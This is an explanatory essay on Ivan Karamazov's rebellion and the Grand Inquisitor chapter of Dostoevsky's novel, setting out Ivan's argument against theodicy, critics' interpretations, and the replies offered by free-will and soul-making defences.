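# Ivan Karamazov's rebellion and the Grand Inquisitor's plan to correct creation

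## What happens in the chapters "Rebellion" and "The Grand Inquisitor"?

*The Brothers Karamazov* is the last novel by the Russian writer Fyodor Dostoevsky (1821–1881). *The Russian Messenger* serialised it in 1879 and 1880. "Rebellion" and "The Grand Inquisitor" are consecutive chapters in the fifth of its twelve books. In "Rebellion", Ivan Karamazov, a young intellectual, tells his younger brother Alyosha that he will not accept a world in which children are tortured, whatever good eventually comes of it. In "The Grand Inquisitor", he tells Alyosha a story about a Spanish cardinal who arrests Christ and tells him that people can be happy only if somebody takes their freedom away. Readers have long argued about how the two chapters fit together, because it seems odd that Ivan, who objects so fiercely to cruelty for a good end, would invent a ruler who burns heretics for one.

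Dostoevsky had himself taken more than one side on these questions. In 1849 the authorities arrested him along with a group of utopian socialists, held him for eight months, sentenced him to be shot and reprieved him at the last moment. He then served four years of hard labour in Siberia. The introduction to a university selection from *The Brothers Karamazov* credits these experiences with turning his youthful idealism into religious orthodoxy. In May 1878, a month after he made his first notes for the novel, his three-year-old son, Alyosha, died.

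The two chapters are part of a murder story. Fyodor Pavlovich Karamazov, a rich and dissolute landowner in a provincial town, has three sons whom he neglected as children. Dmitri, the eldest, a former army officer, is fighting him over an inheritance and a woman. Ivan is twenty-three, educated and sceptical; Dmitri calls him a tomb and Alyosha calls him a riddle. Alyosha, the youngest, is a novice at the local monastery, guided by Father Zosima, an elder (a monk whom others take as their spiritual director). A servant, Smerdyakov, whom the town supposes to be Fyodor Pavlovich's illegitimate son, will later kill the old man and tell Ivan that Ivan taught him that without God everything is permitted. Ivan and Alyosha's conversation takes place before the murder, on the day Zosima is dying. Zosima's life and teaching fill Book VI, where Dostoevsky placed his answer to Ivan.

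### Ivan's Euclidean mind

In Standard Ebooks' *The Brothers Make Friends*, the Constance Garnett translation of Book V's third chapter, Ivan sees Alyosha from a tavern and calls him in. He orders him soup, tea and the cherry jam he liked as a boy. The brothers hardly know each other, and Ivan wants Alyosha to know him before he leaves town, probably the next day. He talks first about his love of life. Against all logic, he loves the sticky leaves of spring and the blue sky, and he expects to go on loving them until he is thirty. Then he turns to what he says young Russians always discuss in taverns, the existence of God and immortality. Those who do not believe in God, he adds, talk about socialism and the remaking of humanity, which are "the same questions turned inside out". With this passing remark, Ivan connects theology to the remaking of society before he discusses either in detail.

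The day before, at his father's table, Ivan had said there is no God. Now he says that he did it to tease Alyosha, and that he accepts God but not the world God made.

Ivan uses geometry to explain his position. If God exists, he says, God made the human mind able to conceive of only three dimensions and of space as Euclid described it, where parallel lines never meet. Some mathematicians suppose that parallel lines may meet somewhere in infinity. Ivan says his "Euclidian earthly mind" cannot understand even that, so he cannot expect to understand God and does not try. He is willing to take on trust that God is wise, that history has a purpose, and that it will end in the harmony, a final state in which victims and tormentors are reconciled and everyone sees what all the suffering was for. But even if he saw the parallel lines meet, he would admit that they had met and still refuse to accept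 the harmony.

An editor's note in the university selection traces Ivan's image of parallel lines that meet at infinity to Nikolay Lobachevsky, the Russian mathematician who had recently developed a non-Euclidean geometry. Ivan's version is a layman's, since parallels that meet at infinity belong more properly to projective geometry. Lobachevsky's distinctive claim was that many lines can pass through a point beside a line without ever crossing that line. Ivan needs only the general idea that something can be true and still lie outside what his mind can picture. He says that he cannot grasp the harmony, but this limit is only part of his position, since he also says that he does not want the harmony and promises to refuse it even after he has seen the proof.

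The blog post *a euclidean mind* reduces Ivan's position to three statements: he accepts God, he accepts God's wisdom and purpose, and he does not accept God's world. Trusting a planner's wisdom while rejecting the plan seems incoherent. The post resolves this by arguing that Ivan concedes God's superiority in principle, but looks at suffering children with the mind God gave him and refuses to accept the world. Yen (2026), in *Dostoevsky within the problem of evil*, distinguishes believing *that* God exists from believing *in* God, so a person can accept the first as a fact and withhold the second on moral grounds. The abstract of *Non-Euclidean Geometries as a Source of Faith in God for F.M. Dostoevsky* takes Ivan less at his word, arguing that someone who cannot accept a world built on laws other than ours has denied himself any sincere belief in God. Ivan's statements in chapter 3 support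 Yen's reading, but later in the conversation Alyosha sorrowfully says that Ivan does not believe in God, and Ivan does not contradict him. Ivan may be granting God's existence only for the sake of argument, though his objection to the harmony would be the same either way.

### The rebellion, and Alyosha's answer

Ivan gives his reasons in the next chapter, *Rebellion* (Standard Ebooks). He first confesses that he has never understood how anyone can love a neighbour at close quarters. He then restricts his case to children, who have done nothing to deserve their suffering, and recounts reports he has copied from newspapers and books. Soldiers in Bulgaria make a baby laugh and then shoot it in the face. Respectable parents lock a girl of five in a freezing outhouse overnight, where she prays to "dear, kind God". A general sets his hounds on a serf boy of eight in front of the boy's mother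 because the boy had lamed a dog with a stone. Ivan asks what the general deserved, and Alyosha, the novice, murmurs that he deserved to be shot. Ivan says that even if the mother one day embraces the general, and they and the boy all praise God's justice, the harmony is not worth the tears of the girl in the outhouse, and so he returns his entrance ticket to it. Alyosha calls this rebellion. Ivan dislikes the word and asks whether Alyosha would agree to be the architect of mankind's final happiness if it required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says softly that he would not.

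Ivan rejects *theodicy*, the attempt to show that a good and all-powerful God is justified in permitting evil. Someone offering a theodicy might argue that suffering improves character, or that God could not have prevented it without abolishing human freedom (the free-will defence). Most people who dispute a theodicy argue that the good is too small to justify the suffering, or that God could have achieved the same good with less suffering. Ivan grants that the explanation may turn out to be correct, but objects to accepting it. Philosophers now use the name *anti-theodicy* for the view that such justifications are themselves morally wrong, and Yen counts Ivan among its main sources.

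Ivan had asked whether anyone in the world could have the right to forgive the torture of a child. Alyosha answers, with flashing eyes, that Christ can forgive everything, for everyone, because he gave his own innocent blood for all, and that the edifice Ivan talks about rests on Christ. Ivan says he has been wondering why Alyosha did not bring Christ up sooner, since people on Alyosha's side usually start there. He then offers to recite "The Grand Inquisitor", a prose poem that he made up about a year ago and never wrote down.

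Ivan tells the story of the Grand Inquisitor because Alyosha has named Christ, not because he is moving from refusing the harmony to proposing something better. He had composed it long before this conversation, and it does not directly answer Alyosha's point. Alyosha was speaking of Christ's right to forgive, whereas the story's Christ is accused over the freedom he left to human beings. The chapters may still have a deeper link, since the same man thought of both, but all this makes it hard to read the second as a conclusion that Ivan draws from the first. Many readers never see the transition between them. According to the reference entry *The Grand Inquisitor*, publishers often print the second chapter by itself as a short story, which Dostoevsky did not intend, and they do not all cut it in the same places.

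### The Inquisitor's story

After a preface on medieval religious drama, Standard Ebooks' *The Grand Inquisitor* moves to sixteenth-century Seville, the day after the Grand Inquisitor has burned almost a hundred heretics before the king and the whole city. Christ comes quietly into the crowd in human form, and everyone recognises him. He gives sight to a blind man. On the cathedral steps he meets a funeral procession carrying a seven-year-old girl, and when her mother pleads with him, he brings the girl back to life. The Inquisitor, a cardinal of nearly ninety in a coarse monk's cassock, watches from a distance and orders his guards to seize Christ. The people make way and bow to the old man. That night the Inquisitor comes alone to the cell and tells Christ that he will burn him in the morning, that the same crowd will help feed the fire, and that Christ has no right to add to what he said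 fifteen centuries ago.

The Inquisitor then gives one long speech about the three temptations, the Gospel episode in which the devil challenges Jesus in the desert to turn stones into bread, to throw himself from the temple so that angels catch him, and to take power over all the kingdoms of the earth. Jesus refused each time. The Inquisitor thinks Jesus refused in order to keep human faith free, and that this was a cruel mistake because only a few strong people can bear such freedom. The rest want someone to worship, someone to keep their conscience and a way for everyone to live in agreement. So the Church has "corrected" Christ's work and built it on miracle, mystery and authority. The Inquisitor admits that it has secretly served the devil for eight centuries. He says it will feed people, organise their work and games, permit their sins and answer every question that troubles them. Thousands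 of millions will be happy, and only the hundred thousand who rule them will suffer, because they must lie about a heaven that does not exist for those who trust them. Christ listens in silence and then kisses the old man on the lips. The old man shudders, opens the door and tells him never to come back. Ivan says that the kiss glows in the old man's heart, but that he "adheres to his idea".

The Inquisitor's main target is *freedom of conscience*, which here means the freedom to decide for oneself what is good and what is evil. This is different from the freedom to act on that decision. A prisoner who judges his jailers to be in the wrong has freedom of conscience but almost no freedom of action. A citizen who may choose any trade, but must ask an official whether it is right or wrong, is in the opposite position. The Inquisitor also means to control a good deal of conduct, including who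 may have children. But he is willing to let his subjects sin, provided they have his permission and leave the judgement to him. He thinks they will be grateful to be spared the pain of deciding for themselves.

### Whose words are these?

Alyosha first responds that the poem praises Jesus, though Ivan meant it to blame him. He objects that the Orthodox Church understands freedom differently, that real Inquisitors simply want power, and that the old man's whole secret is that he does not believe in God. Ivan cheerfully concedes the last point. When Alyosha asks whether Ivan too is on the old man's side, Ivan laughs and calls the poem the senseless work of a senseless student. Alyosha kisses him as Christ kissed the Inquisitor, Ivan accuses him of plagiarism, and they part. Alyosha almost runs back to the monastery, where Zosima is dying.

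Dostoevsky writes a narrator, the narrator reports what Ivan says, and Ivan invents the Inquisitor. The Inquisitor in turn puts words in the devil's mouth. His version of the first temptation, with its promise that mankind will run after Christ like a flock of sheep, is his own gloss on the Gospel, as he acknowledges. A sentence such as "man is weaker than Christ believed" therefore belongs first to a fictional cardinal in a fictional student's poem. Attributing the view to Ivan requires evidence from what he says himself, and attributing it to Dostoevsky requires evidence from outside the scene, such as his letters.

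Critics disagree about how closely the Inquisitor's views match Ivan's. The literary scholar Victor Terras treated the old man as a projection of Ivan's innermost thoughts and in that sense his double. Mjør (2021), in *Ivan Karamazov as a Philosophical Type*, finds little in the text to support this. He compared what Ivan says directly with what other characters report him as saying, and found that the most nihilistic statements nearly always come from the reports. "Everything is permitted" first comes from Miusov, a relative retelling a conversation held mostly among ladies, and several other characters then repeat it. Alyosha brings it up in the tavern. Speaking for himself, Ivan mostly defends the vulnerable, and Mjør finds no passage where he defends despotic rule.

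Mjør is right about despotism, I think the text shows, though Ivan is not as clean as the pattern suggests.

When Alyosha quotes the formula at him, Ivan turns pale and says he will not renounce it. He also argues in his own voice that an Inquisitor who lies to people out of love for them is a tragic figure, and that there has probably always been such a man at the head of the Roman Church. These remarks show sympathy for the Inquisitor but do not endorse his programme.

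The Christ of the poem is similarly hard to interpret, because he speaks only to the dead girl, telling her to rise, and everything a reader learns about the freedom he stands for comes from the Inquisitor, who is prosecuting him. First Things' *Ivan Karamazov’s Mistake* argues that this idea of freedom is Ivan's, close to a modern secular one, and that Dostoevsky thought it an abomination. Yen instead reads Dostoevsky as agreeing with the Inquisitor that freedom is a heavy burden and disagreeing only about whether it is worth carrying. Alyosha's protest about the Orthodox Church gives the first view some support in the novel, but he never explains the Orthodox idea of freedom.

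Ivan's reason for talking to Alyosha is uncertain. At the end of chapter 3 he says, smiling like a child, that perhaps he wants Alyosha to heal him, but a few pages later he says he will not give Alyosha up to Zosima. Yang (2025), in *Well, go, love Ivan!*, gives more weight to the first remark and argues that Ivan never set out to win the debate but hoped Zosima's teaching would convince him.

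## What does Ivan refuse when he returns his ticket?

When Ivan returns his ticket, he gives up his own place in a harmony that part of him longs for. He spends most of "Rebellion" trying to show that nothing could make its price, the torture of children, acceptable. He jokes, changes the subject and complains of a headache as he goes, so readers have to put the argument in order for themselves. It runs roughly like this:

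1. Small children suffer terribly, and no guilt of their own explains it.
2. Nothing that comes afterwards, whether knowledge, punishment or reconciliation, makes up for what they suffered.
3. Nobody else has the right to forgive their torturers on their behalf.
4. So the harmony, if it comes, will rest on a wrong that nobody has put right.
5. Anyone who takes a place in the harmony agrees that the wrong was worth it, and an honest person cannot agree to that.

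Ivan says only that an honest man is bound to give the ticket back as soon as possible, and he never states the last step of his argument.

### Why Ivan talks only about children

Ivan had meant to talk about the suffering of mankind in general, but he limits himself to children. He says this cuts his argument to a tenth of its size and weakens it, but also makes it clearer. He chooses children partly because people can love them at close quarters, even when they are dirty or ugly, and partly because adults have "eaten the apple". In Genesis, Adam and Eve eat fruit that God has forbidden them, learn good and evil from it, and lose paradise. Ivan says that adults are still eating it. They know right from wrong and do wrong anyway, so a believer can always reply that an adult in pain is being punished for something. That reply does not work for small children, who have not eaten the apple.

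Charles Larmore, in Evdokimova and Golstein's collection *Dostoevsky Beyond Dostoevsky* (2016), thinks Ivan is alluding to St Augustine's explanation of evil. Augustine argued that human beings brought evil into the world by freely disobeying God, and that the misery of human history is both the result and the just punishment. Ivan partly agrees about adults. He says they wanted freedom although they knew it would make them unhappy, so there is no need to pity them. By leaving adults out, he accepts Augustine's explanation for nine-tenths of the world's suffering and asks only about the rest. This weakens his case less than he thinks, because if no good can justify the torture of one child, it does not matter how much other suffering a believer can explain.

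Ivan argues mainly from two cases, the girl locked in the freezing privy and the boy killed by the general's hounds. The girl's parents beat her until she was bruised all over, and they shut her in the privy because she had not woken up and asked to go. Her mother slept through her groans. The girl is too young to understand what is happening to her, and Ivan uses her case against the idea that knowledge justifies suffering. The boy had thrown a stone in play, and the general kept him locked up overnight before the hunt. Ivan believes that the authorities later declared the general unfit to run his estates. He uses the boy's case to talk about forgiveness, because the boy's mother and the general might one day embrace.

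Dostoevsky took these stories from published accounts. In a letter of 10 May 1879, which Grant (1996) quotes in the notes to *Freedom*, he told his editor, Nikolay Lyubimov, that everything Ivan says about the children had really happened and that he could show where the newspapers had printed it. According to Trakakis (2021), in *‘And Therefore I Hasten to Return My Ticket’*, the story of the general came from the same journal that was serialising the novel. Ivan says he wants to "stick to the fact", and using real cases helps his argument because an opponent cannot dismiss the children as a thought experiment.

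### The justifications he rejects

Ivan has heard people say that without such cruelty human beings could not have known good and evil. He does not deny that the knowledge is valuable or that it requires suffering, but he answers that the whole world of knowledge is not worth the girl's prayer. It also matters that other people gain the knowledge, while the girl suffers without being able to understand why. Tracy (1992), in *Victimization and the Problem of Evil*, makes a similar complaint about modern defences of God that appeal to the value of moral life, since a child who dies young hardly gets to share in that life.

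Another justification is that children suffer for the sins of their fathers. Ivan accepts that adults share in one another's guilt and even punishment, but he says that children have no part in this. At first he says flatly that the innocent must not suffer for another's sins. Later he retreats to saying that if children really do share their fathers' guilt, this truth "is not of this world" and he cannot comprehend it. A believer could agree that he cannot comprehend it without conceding anything. Ivan has a stronger reply to the related excuse that the child would have grown up and sinned anyway. He attributes this excuse to "some jester" and answers that the boy did not grow up, because dogs tore him to pieces at eight.

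Ivan does not think that sending the torturers to hell would solve anything. He does want justice. He says that he must have it or he will destroy himself, and he wants it on earth, where he can see it. He cries "Bravo!" when Alyosha wants the general shot. But the children have already been tortured, and hell cannot change that. It would only add suffering, and he says he does not want any more. He also asks what becomes of the harmony if there is a hell. A believer therefore has to either punish the general and give up universal reconciliation or let him off and leave the boy's death unanswered.

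That leaves the reconciliation itself, which Ivan takes seriously. He wants to see the victim rise up and embrace his murderer, and to be there when everyone suddenly understands what it was all for. He says that all religions are built on this longing and that he is a believer. He admits that if he were there, he might join the mother, the general and the boy in praising God's justice, so he wants to renounce the harmony now, "while there is still time", before he comes to accept it.

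Ivan decides now that no later discovery will count, which is an odd way to treat his own future opinion. People normally think they should change their minds when they learn more, and Ivan has just granted that all will be made clear at the end of history. He may suspect that he would give in because the joy of the occasion had swept him along, not because anyone had undone the harm to the boy. But he cannot know this in advance, and his decision also rules out changing his mind for a good reason.

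A story Ivan tells earlier in the chapter helps explain his suspicion. Richard was an illegitimate child whose parents gave him to Swiss shepherds when he was six. The shepherds half starved him and beat him when he stole the pigs' food. He grew up wild, killed an old man in a robbery and went to prison in Geneva, where pastors and charitable ladies taught him to read and converted him. On the day of his execution they kissed him, called him their brother and told him that this was the happiest day of his life. Richard wept and agreed, and was then beheaded. Ivan does not connect this scene with the harmony, but it has the same embraces, tears and agreement that God is good. Even Richard, who had suffered most, joins in, although nobody has answered for what the shepherds did to him as a boy.

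### Who may forgive the general?

Ivan says that he does not want the mother to embrace the general who killed her son. He thinks she may forgive the general for what she suffered when he killed her child and made her watch, but she has no right to forgive him for what the boy suffered. This is an ordinary idea about forgiveness. If a man robs your neighbour, you cannot forgive him on your neighbour's behalf.

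Ivan then adds that she must not forgive the torturer "even if the child were to forgive him". This goes beyond the ordinary idea, and he does not explain it. He may mean only that the boy's forgiveness would not give his mother the right to forgive the general for what the boy suffered. In that case the boy himself could still forgive the general, and the scene in which all three praise God might be possible. But Ivan goes on to ask whether anyone in the whole world could have the right to forgive, as if the boy did not have it either. His argument needs this stronger claim, because otherwise a believer can answer that the victims themselves will forgive at the end of time. He could have argued that an eight-year-old cannot grasp what he is forgiving, or that a boy whom heaven has made perfectly happy can no longer speak for the terrified child in the yard, but he does neither. This gap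 is a weakness in step 3, and Alyosha targets it directly when he replies that Christ has the right to forgive everything.

### Accepting God's harmony and believing in it

Ivan comes close to concluding that the harmony is impossible when he says that the children's tears must be atoned for, "or there can be no harmony". But he then says that he does not want the harmony, and that he would rather keep his "unsatisfied indignation, even if I were wrong". This is a different conclusion, because if the harmony cannot exist, there is nothing to refuse. Ivan seems to believe both that it cannot be a true harmony and that he would turn it down even if it were.

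Trakakis sums up Ivan's position as "Even if Christianity is true, I don't accept Christianity." He compares this to saying "Even if you leave right now, you still won't catch the train." The speaker means that you will miss the train whether or not you leave now, and is correcting your assumption that leaving now would help. Ivan is likewise rejecting his listener's assumption that a reasonable person will accept the Christian account of the end of history if it is true.

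Trakakis thinks Yen's distinction between believing that God exists and believing in God describes only part of this. In Matthew's Gospel, Peter starts walking across the water to Jesus, takes fright and begins to sink, and Jesus tells him off for having so little faith. Peter believes that Jesus has power over the sea but fails to trust him, and the Gospel treats this as a failing. But Ivan thinks he is doing the only decent thing, and that accepting the harmony would betray the children. Trakakis also points to a letter Dostoevsky wrote in 1854, soon after he left prison, saying that if someone proved to him that the truth lay outside Christ, he would rather stay with Christ than with the truth. Dostoevsky sides with Christ and Ivan with the children, but both put loyalty ahead of being right.

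Ivan's conclusion differs from that of the problem of evil as philosophers usually discuss it. In its logical form, the problem is that an all-knowing, all-powerful and wholly good God could not exist alongside evil. In its evidential form, it is that particular evils make God's existence unlikely. William Rowe's well-known example is a fawn that dies in agony in a forest fire, apparently for no purpose. Both arguments are about whether God exists, and a believer could in principle answer both by finding a good enough reason for God to permit the evil, but Ivan would still return his ticket if there were such a reason.

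Many readers nevertheless take him to be arguing that there is no God. Gabor (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and Fr. Zosima’s Responsibility Before All*, notes that people often describe the chapter as a powerful defence of the idea that unexplained evil is inconsistent with God's existence. Larmore holds that the problem of evil has led Ivan to see atheism as the only coherent position. But the passage Larmore quotes as evidence ends with Ivan saying that he cannot accept the harmony, which is a different claim. Larmore also takes "harmony" to mean the just punishment God has arranged for human wrongdoing, although Ivan thinks that punishment in hell would spoil the harmony.

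Betenson (2015), in *Ivan Karamazov is a Hopeless Romantic*, is closer to the text. He argues that Ivan offers no argument against God's existence and stands for a "non-cognitive atheism", a way of rejecting God other than by believing that he does not exist. Betenson's doctoral thesis, *The problem of evil as a moral objection to theism* (2015), argues more generally that the premises of the problem of evil are value judgements, so they cannot show that God does not exist, but they can show that believing in him is morally objectionable. This general claim is open to dispute, because if "God" means a being who would never allow pointless cruelty, then a value judgement about which cruelties are pointless does bear on whether God exists. Betenson's reading of Ivan does not depend on settling this dispute.

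The philosopher Stewart Sutherland argued that the God Ivan accepts is a false one, a puppet for students to debate in taverns, and that saying "I accept God" without love or reverence amounts to rejecting him. This reading makes Ivan's position less strange, but Trakakis objects that it makes the rebellion too easy, since Ivan would only be defying a God whom nobody worships. He wants to read Ivan as refusing the real God, whose ways are just.

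Trakakis goes too far in the other direction when he says that Ivan has no intention of disputing God's justice and is prepared to sing along with everyone else at the end. In the Standard Ebooks text, Ivan says that he may perhaps cry "Thou art just, O Lord!" but does not want to. This is the most exact statement of what he refuses. Everyone in the harmony praises God's justice, so nobody can enter it and keep quiet about the children. If Ivan could enjoy heaven while still saying that their torture was inexcusable, his reason for staying out would be much weaker. Plenty of people would use a medicine that doctors had discovered through cruel experiments, provided nobody asked them to call the experiments right.

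### Is it a principle, a feeling or pride?

Tracy finds in Ivan's speech the principle that nobody may sacrifice innocent people against their will for the general good, even if the good outweighs the harm. Critics make the same objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. Philosophers call such a rule an agent-centred restriction. It forbids a person to do certain things to individuals, even when doing them would lead to a better result. On this reading, there is no point in telling Ivan how wonderful the harmony will be, because he is not weighing it against the children's pain.

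The principle explains why Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would agree to be the architect. It fits less well with Ivan's talk of money. He says that the harmony is "not worth" the girl's tears, that the price is too high and that it is "beyond our means". He sounds as if he has weighed the harmony against the suffering. He may be speaking loosely, or he may think that the children's suffering weighs so much that nothing could outweigh it. The difference matters because the offer of a greater good might sway someone who merely finds the price too high, but not someone who believes that children's suffering may never be traded for any good.

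Tracy also points out that Ivan leaves unclear whether God uses the children's suffering to bring about the harmony, or only permits it because he cannot have the harmony otherwise. Ivan also leaves unclear whether the children will share in the harmony, though he imagines the boy joining in the hymn, which suggests that they will. Tracy thinks that Ivan would object in every case, but that the cases differ morally. It is worse to sacrifice a child for the benefit of strangers than to let a child suffer on the way to a happiness that he will share. Ivan's principle has to be broad enough to cover even the mildest case, which makes it harder to defend.

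It must also cover Ivan himself, who has not tortured anyone and is not being asked to create the world. He is only a guest with a ticket, and a rule against harming innocents does not require a guest to stay at home. To justify staying away, he needs step 5, the idea that by taking his seat he would be approving what was done. This is plausible only because the guests have to sing God's praise.

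An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine traces the rebellion to the feeling of moral outrage, but adds that readers can assess it as an argument because Ivan also expresses it as one. The essay's version of the argument begins with the premise that any being who knows of an evil and could prevent it, but does not, is "morally reprobate". This is too strong, because it would condemn a parent who lets a doctor give a child a painful injection. Ivan needs the narrower premise that no reason could excuse allowing what happened to the girl and the boy. He does not derive this from anything more basic, but expects Alyosha to see it when he hears the stories.

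This is not wrong in itself. A person who felt nothing on hearing about the girl in the privy would have misunderstood something about her, and horror may be how people recognise that a child's torture is not simply one harm among others. The problem is that Ivan also refuses to let anything correct the feeling. He says that he decided long ago not to understand, because if he tries to understand he will be "false to the fact". Whether this is defensible depends on what he thinks he could be wrong about. Trakakis takes him to mean the truth of Christianity and the harmony. On that reading the remark is consistent, because his moral judgement could stand even if he were wrong about those facts. But his words could also mean that he would stay indignant even if his indignation were morally mistaken, and in that case he has stopped arguing.

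Some religious readers have attributed the rebellion to pride. González Vallejos (2026), in *La rebelión de Iván Karamázov*, examines this view in the Catholic theologians Romano Guardini and Henri de Lubac. Guardini thought that Ivan took a sickly pleasure in pain and wanted to seize God's right to lay down the moral law. De Lubac found a "demonic pride" in several of Dostoevsky's characters. González Vallejos replies that these readings confuse Ivan's rebellion with his doctrine that if God does not exist, everything is permitted. He agrees that the doctrine may be called diabolical. But in the rebellion, he argues, Ivan is not trying to take God's place and behaves like a moral rigorist who would rather lose heaven than accept an injustice. González Vallejos describes returning the ticket as an act of honesty and a kind of self-sacrifice, and he thinks the conflict between the rebellion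 and the doctrine eventually drives Ivan mad.

The distinction is a good one, because the rebellion makes no sense unless some things are forbidden. Ivan's tone mostly supports it too. He calls himself a bug and returns the ticket "most respectfully", a phrase that *The Motif of Returning the Ticket to God* (2023) explains by Dostoevsky's mixed sources, the rebellious Schiller and Belinsky and the submissive Joseph de Maistre. But the charge of pride still has some basis. Ivan tells a bereaved mother what she may and may not forgive, and he speaks for children who never asked him to. Grant also reports Victor Terras's suggestion that Ivan takes a perverse pleasure in his stories. Ivan does announce that he has "still better things about children", though he may be joking bitterly because he can hardly bear what he is describing. Even if Terras is right about Ivan's character, the boy's death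 is no easier to justify.

Ivan's stated motive is a more awkward problem. He says he refuses the harmony "from love for humanity", but he began by confessing that he cannot understand loving one's neighbours. He had read that a saint, John the Merciful, took a freezing beggar into his bed and breathed into his diseased mouth to warm him. Ivan is convinced that the saint forced himself to do it, out of duty and as a penance. He says people can love others at a distance, but once a man shows his face, love is gone. He adds that nobody can know how much another person suffers, and that people are reluctant even to admit that he suffers, perhaps because he smells bad or has a stupid face or once trod on their foot. Ivan thinks beggars ought to stay out of sight and ask for charity through the newspapers.

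Ivan has only read about most of the suffering children he describes, and he has never had to look after any of them. He says that adults have eaten the apple and the devil can take them all, so the humanity he loves is mostly children. The girl in the privy has the same claim to justice whether the person who speaks up for her is warm or cold, so this does not refute Ivan. But it casts doubt on his account of his motives and on his belief that everyone finds it as hard to love people as he does. Alyosha says that Father Zosima has often spoken of this difficulty too, and that a face puts off people who have had little practice in loving. He adds that there is a great deal of love in mankind, some of it almost like Christ's. Ivan answers that he knows nothing of it so far.

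## Can God's harmony be defended against Ivan?

A believer who wants to defend the harmony can say that God had a good enough reason to leave the girl in the privy, or that he will make it up to her afterwards. Philosophers have mostly looked for such a reason, and the one they offer most often is human freedom.

### Freedom and who pays for it

The best-known modern version of the free-will defence is in *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974), by the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Near the start, he quotes Ivan's story of the soldiers and the baby as an example of human cruelty. But he is arguing with the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who used the logical form of the problem of evil to argue that believers contradict themselves.

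Plantinga can answer Mackie without saying why God permits evil. Two statements are consistent if both could be true together, so he needs only one possible story in which they are, and the story need not be true. In his example, someone who believes that thinking is just movement of the larynx might insist that Jones, who has not moved his larynx since 30 April, cannot have done any thinking in May. To show that Jones could have, it is enough to imagine him recovering from a throat operation and writing a splendid paper on Kant. Plantinga calls a possible story about God's reasons a "defence", whereas a theodicy claims to give God's actual reason.

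In Plantinga's story, a person is free to do something if no earlier events or laws of nature settle whether he will do it. The freedom is morally significant if one choice is right and the other wrong, as with keeping a promise but not with choosing a breakfast cereal. A world where people with this freedom do more good than evil is worth more, other things being equal, than a world with no free people. God can create such people, but he cannot make them do only what is right, because then they would not be free. So he has to leave them able to do evil, and some of them do it.

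Mackie asked why God did not create only people who would always freely choose well, since nothing in logic rules this out. Plantinga replies that even an all-powerful God cannot bring about every possible world, because which world comes about depends partly on what free people do in it. Perhaps God could not have created a world with as much moral good as ours and less moral evil. Plantinga's argument requires only that this be possible, which may well be enough to answer Mackie.

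Ivan could accept all of Plantinga's story, since he already blames adults for what they did with their freedom. But he asks what children have to do with it, and the story contains no answer, because the girl who spends the night in the frost suffers from her parents' freedom, not her own. Tracy's complaint about children who die young also applies, since the good that Plantinga names is moral life. The complaint is strongest in the case of the murdered boy, because the girl, as far as Ivan tells us, lived and may have grown up to make free choices of her own. Plantinga also suggests that fallen angels might cause disease and other natural evils, and a defence requires only that this be possible. Tracy points out that, in that case, humans suffer so that angels can have a moral life.

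God could apparently have left the girl's parents free and still spared her, by letting them decide to lock her in the privy and then making the lock fail. Defenders usually reply that if cruelty never worked, people would learn that their choices could not hurt anyone, and choosing between good and evil would stop being serious. That is a reason not to break every lock, but people would still have taken morality seriously if this one had failed. A defender can say the same of each lock taken singly, and add that God has to limit how many he breaks. Perhaps he does, but then the girl suffers only because her lock was not one of them.

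Plantinga says that neither a defence nor a theodicy gives any hint of God's reason for a particular evil, and that neither is meant to help someone whose faith is failing.

Tracy tries to make the defence meet Ivan's objection by adding a rule that God must not create people whose lives, through no fault of their own, are on balance bad for them. If there is life after death, God can keep this rule even for a murdered child, by giving him a share in God's love that far outweighs what he suffered. Tracy does not think God owes anyone more than that, because life is a gift to which nobody had a right, and someone who receives a gift that is good on the whole cannot complain that it is not better. So God may let a person suffer more than that person's own good requires, if this improves the overall balance of good and evil.

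This argument about gifts would excuse too much. The girl's parents also gave her life, but they may not lock her in a privy merely because her life is good on the whole. Tracy would answer that God, unlike the parents, permits her suffering for everyone's sake, and that people who benefit from a common life may owe it some sacrifice. But Ivan rejects letting a child suffer for everyone's sake, and a five-year-old girl is unlikely to owe such a sacrifice. Ivan has already imagined the murdered boy praising God in heaven, and he still thinks the harmony is not worth the suffering.

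### Suffering that forms souls

The British philosopher John Hick thought that a world with suffering serves a purpose that a painless one could not. Peped's *Extract 1* (2012) reproduces a passage from his *Philosophy of Religion* (1963) that describes the world as a place of "soul-making", where free beings grapple with tasks and challenges and may become "children of God". According to EBSCO's summary of his *Evil and the God of Love*, he drew on Irenaeus, an early Christian bishop, and criticised the traditional interpretation of the Fall. In Hick's view, people begin immature rather than perfect, and they could not grow in a world without danger or pain. This helps explain cold, disease and accidents, which hurt people even when nobody has chosen wrongly.

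Tracy explains why some suffering might have to be undeserved. Suppose everyone suffered exactly what they deserved, so that cheating on your taxes gave you an illness that lasted until you paid what you owed with interest. Nobody else could cure you, and people who tried to ease your pain might only encourage you to keep refusing to pay. Such a world would have little room for compassion. Hick likewise argues that the mystery of seemingly excessive and pointless suffering contributes to soul-making.

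Soul-making does not seem to help the girl, since a night in the frost with excrement in her mouth is more likely to damage a five-year-old's character than to improve it. Practical Ethics' *God and the problem of evil* grants Hick's premises about souls and still concludes that he cannot justify the type or amount of evil in the world. Other people might learn pity from hearing about her, but then God would be using her for their education. Ivan protests against this when he says he has surely not suffered merely to "manure the soil of the future harmony for somebody else".

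Many people die before suffering has done them any good. Hick, in *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, says that a Christian theodicy therefore needs a life after death, in which God re-creates the person and perhaps puts him through further soul-making, before a final happiness that Jesus compared to a banquet. This answers Ivan's complaint that the boy never grew up, since he can finish growing after death. But if he can become a child of God then, under kinder conditions, he did not need to be killed by dogs to become one.

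Eleonore Stump, whose theory Tracy discusses, tries to defend God without having him use one person for another's benefit. She holds that God lets people suffer against their will only for their own good, above all to make them see what is wrong with them and turn to him. She in effect accepts Ivan's principle, but she has to say that the boy's own interests were best served when the general set the hounds on him. Tracy finds this stunningly counter-intuitive, and the claim is especially hard to believe of small children, who in Ivan's view have not yet done anything they need to turn away from.

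### Can God make it up to the girl herself?

In *Horrendous Evil and the Goodness of God*, the philosopher and Episcopal priest Marilyn McCord Adams asks how God could still be good to people who suffered what she calls horrendous evils, rather than looking for God's reason for allowing them. Such evils give everyone reason to doubt, at least at first sight, that the life of a person who suffered or committed them could be a great good to that person on the whole. Her examples include the Nazi death camps, slow starvation and child abuse of the kind Ivan describes. *Evil and the limits of theology* calls it a "classic move" to bring Ivan into discussions of evil, and credits Adams with the most thorough development of his point.

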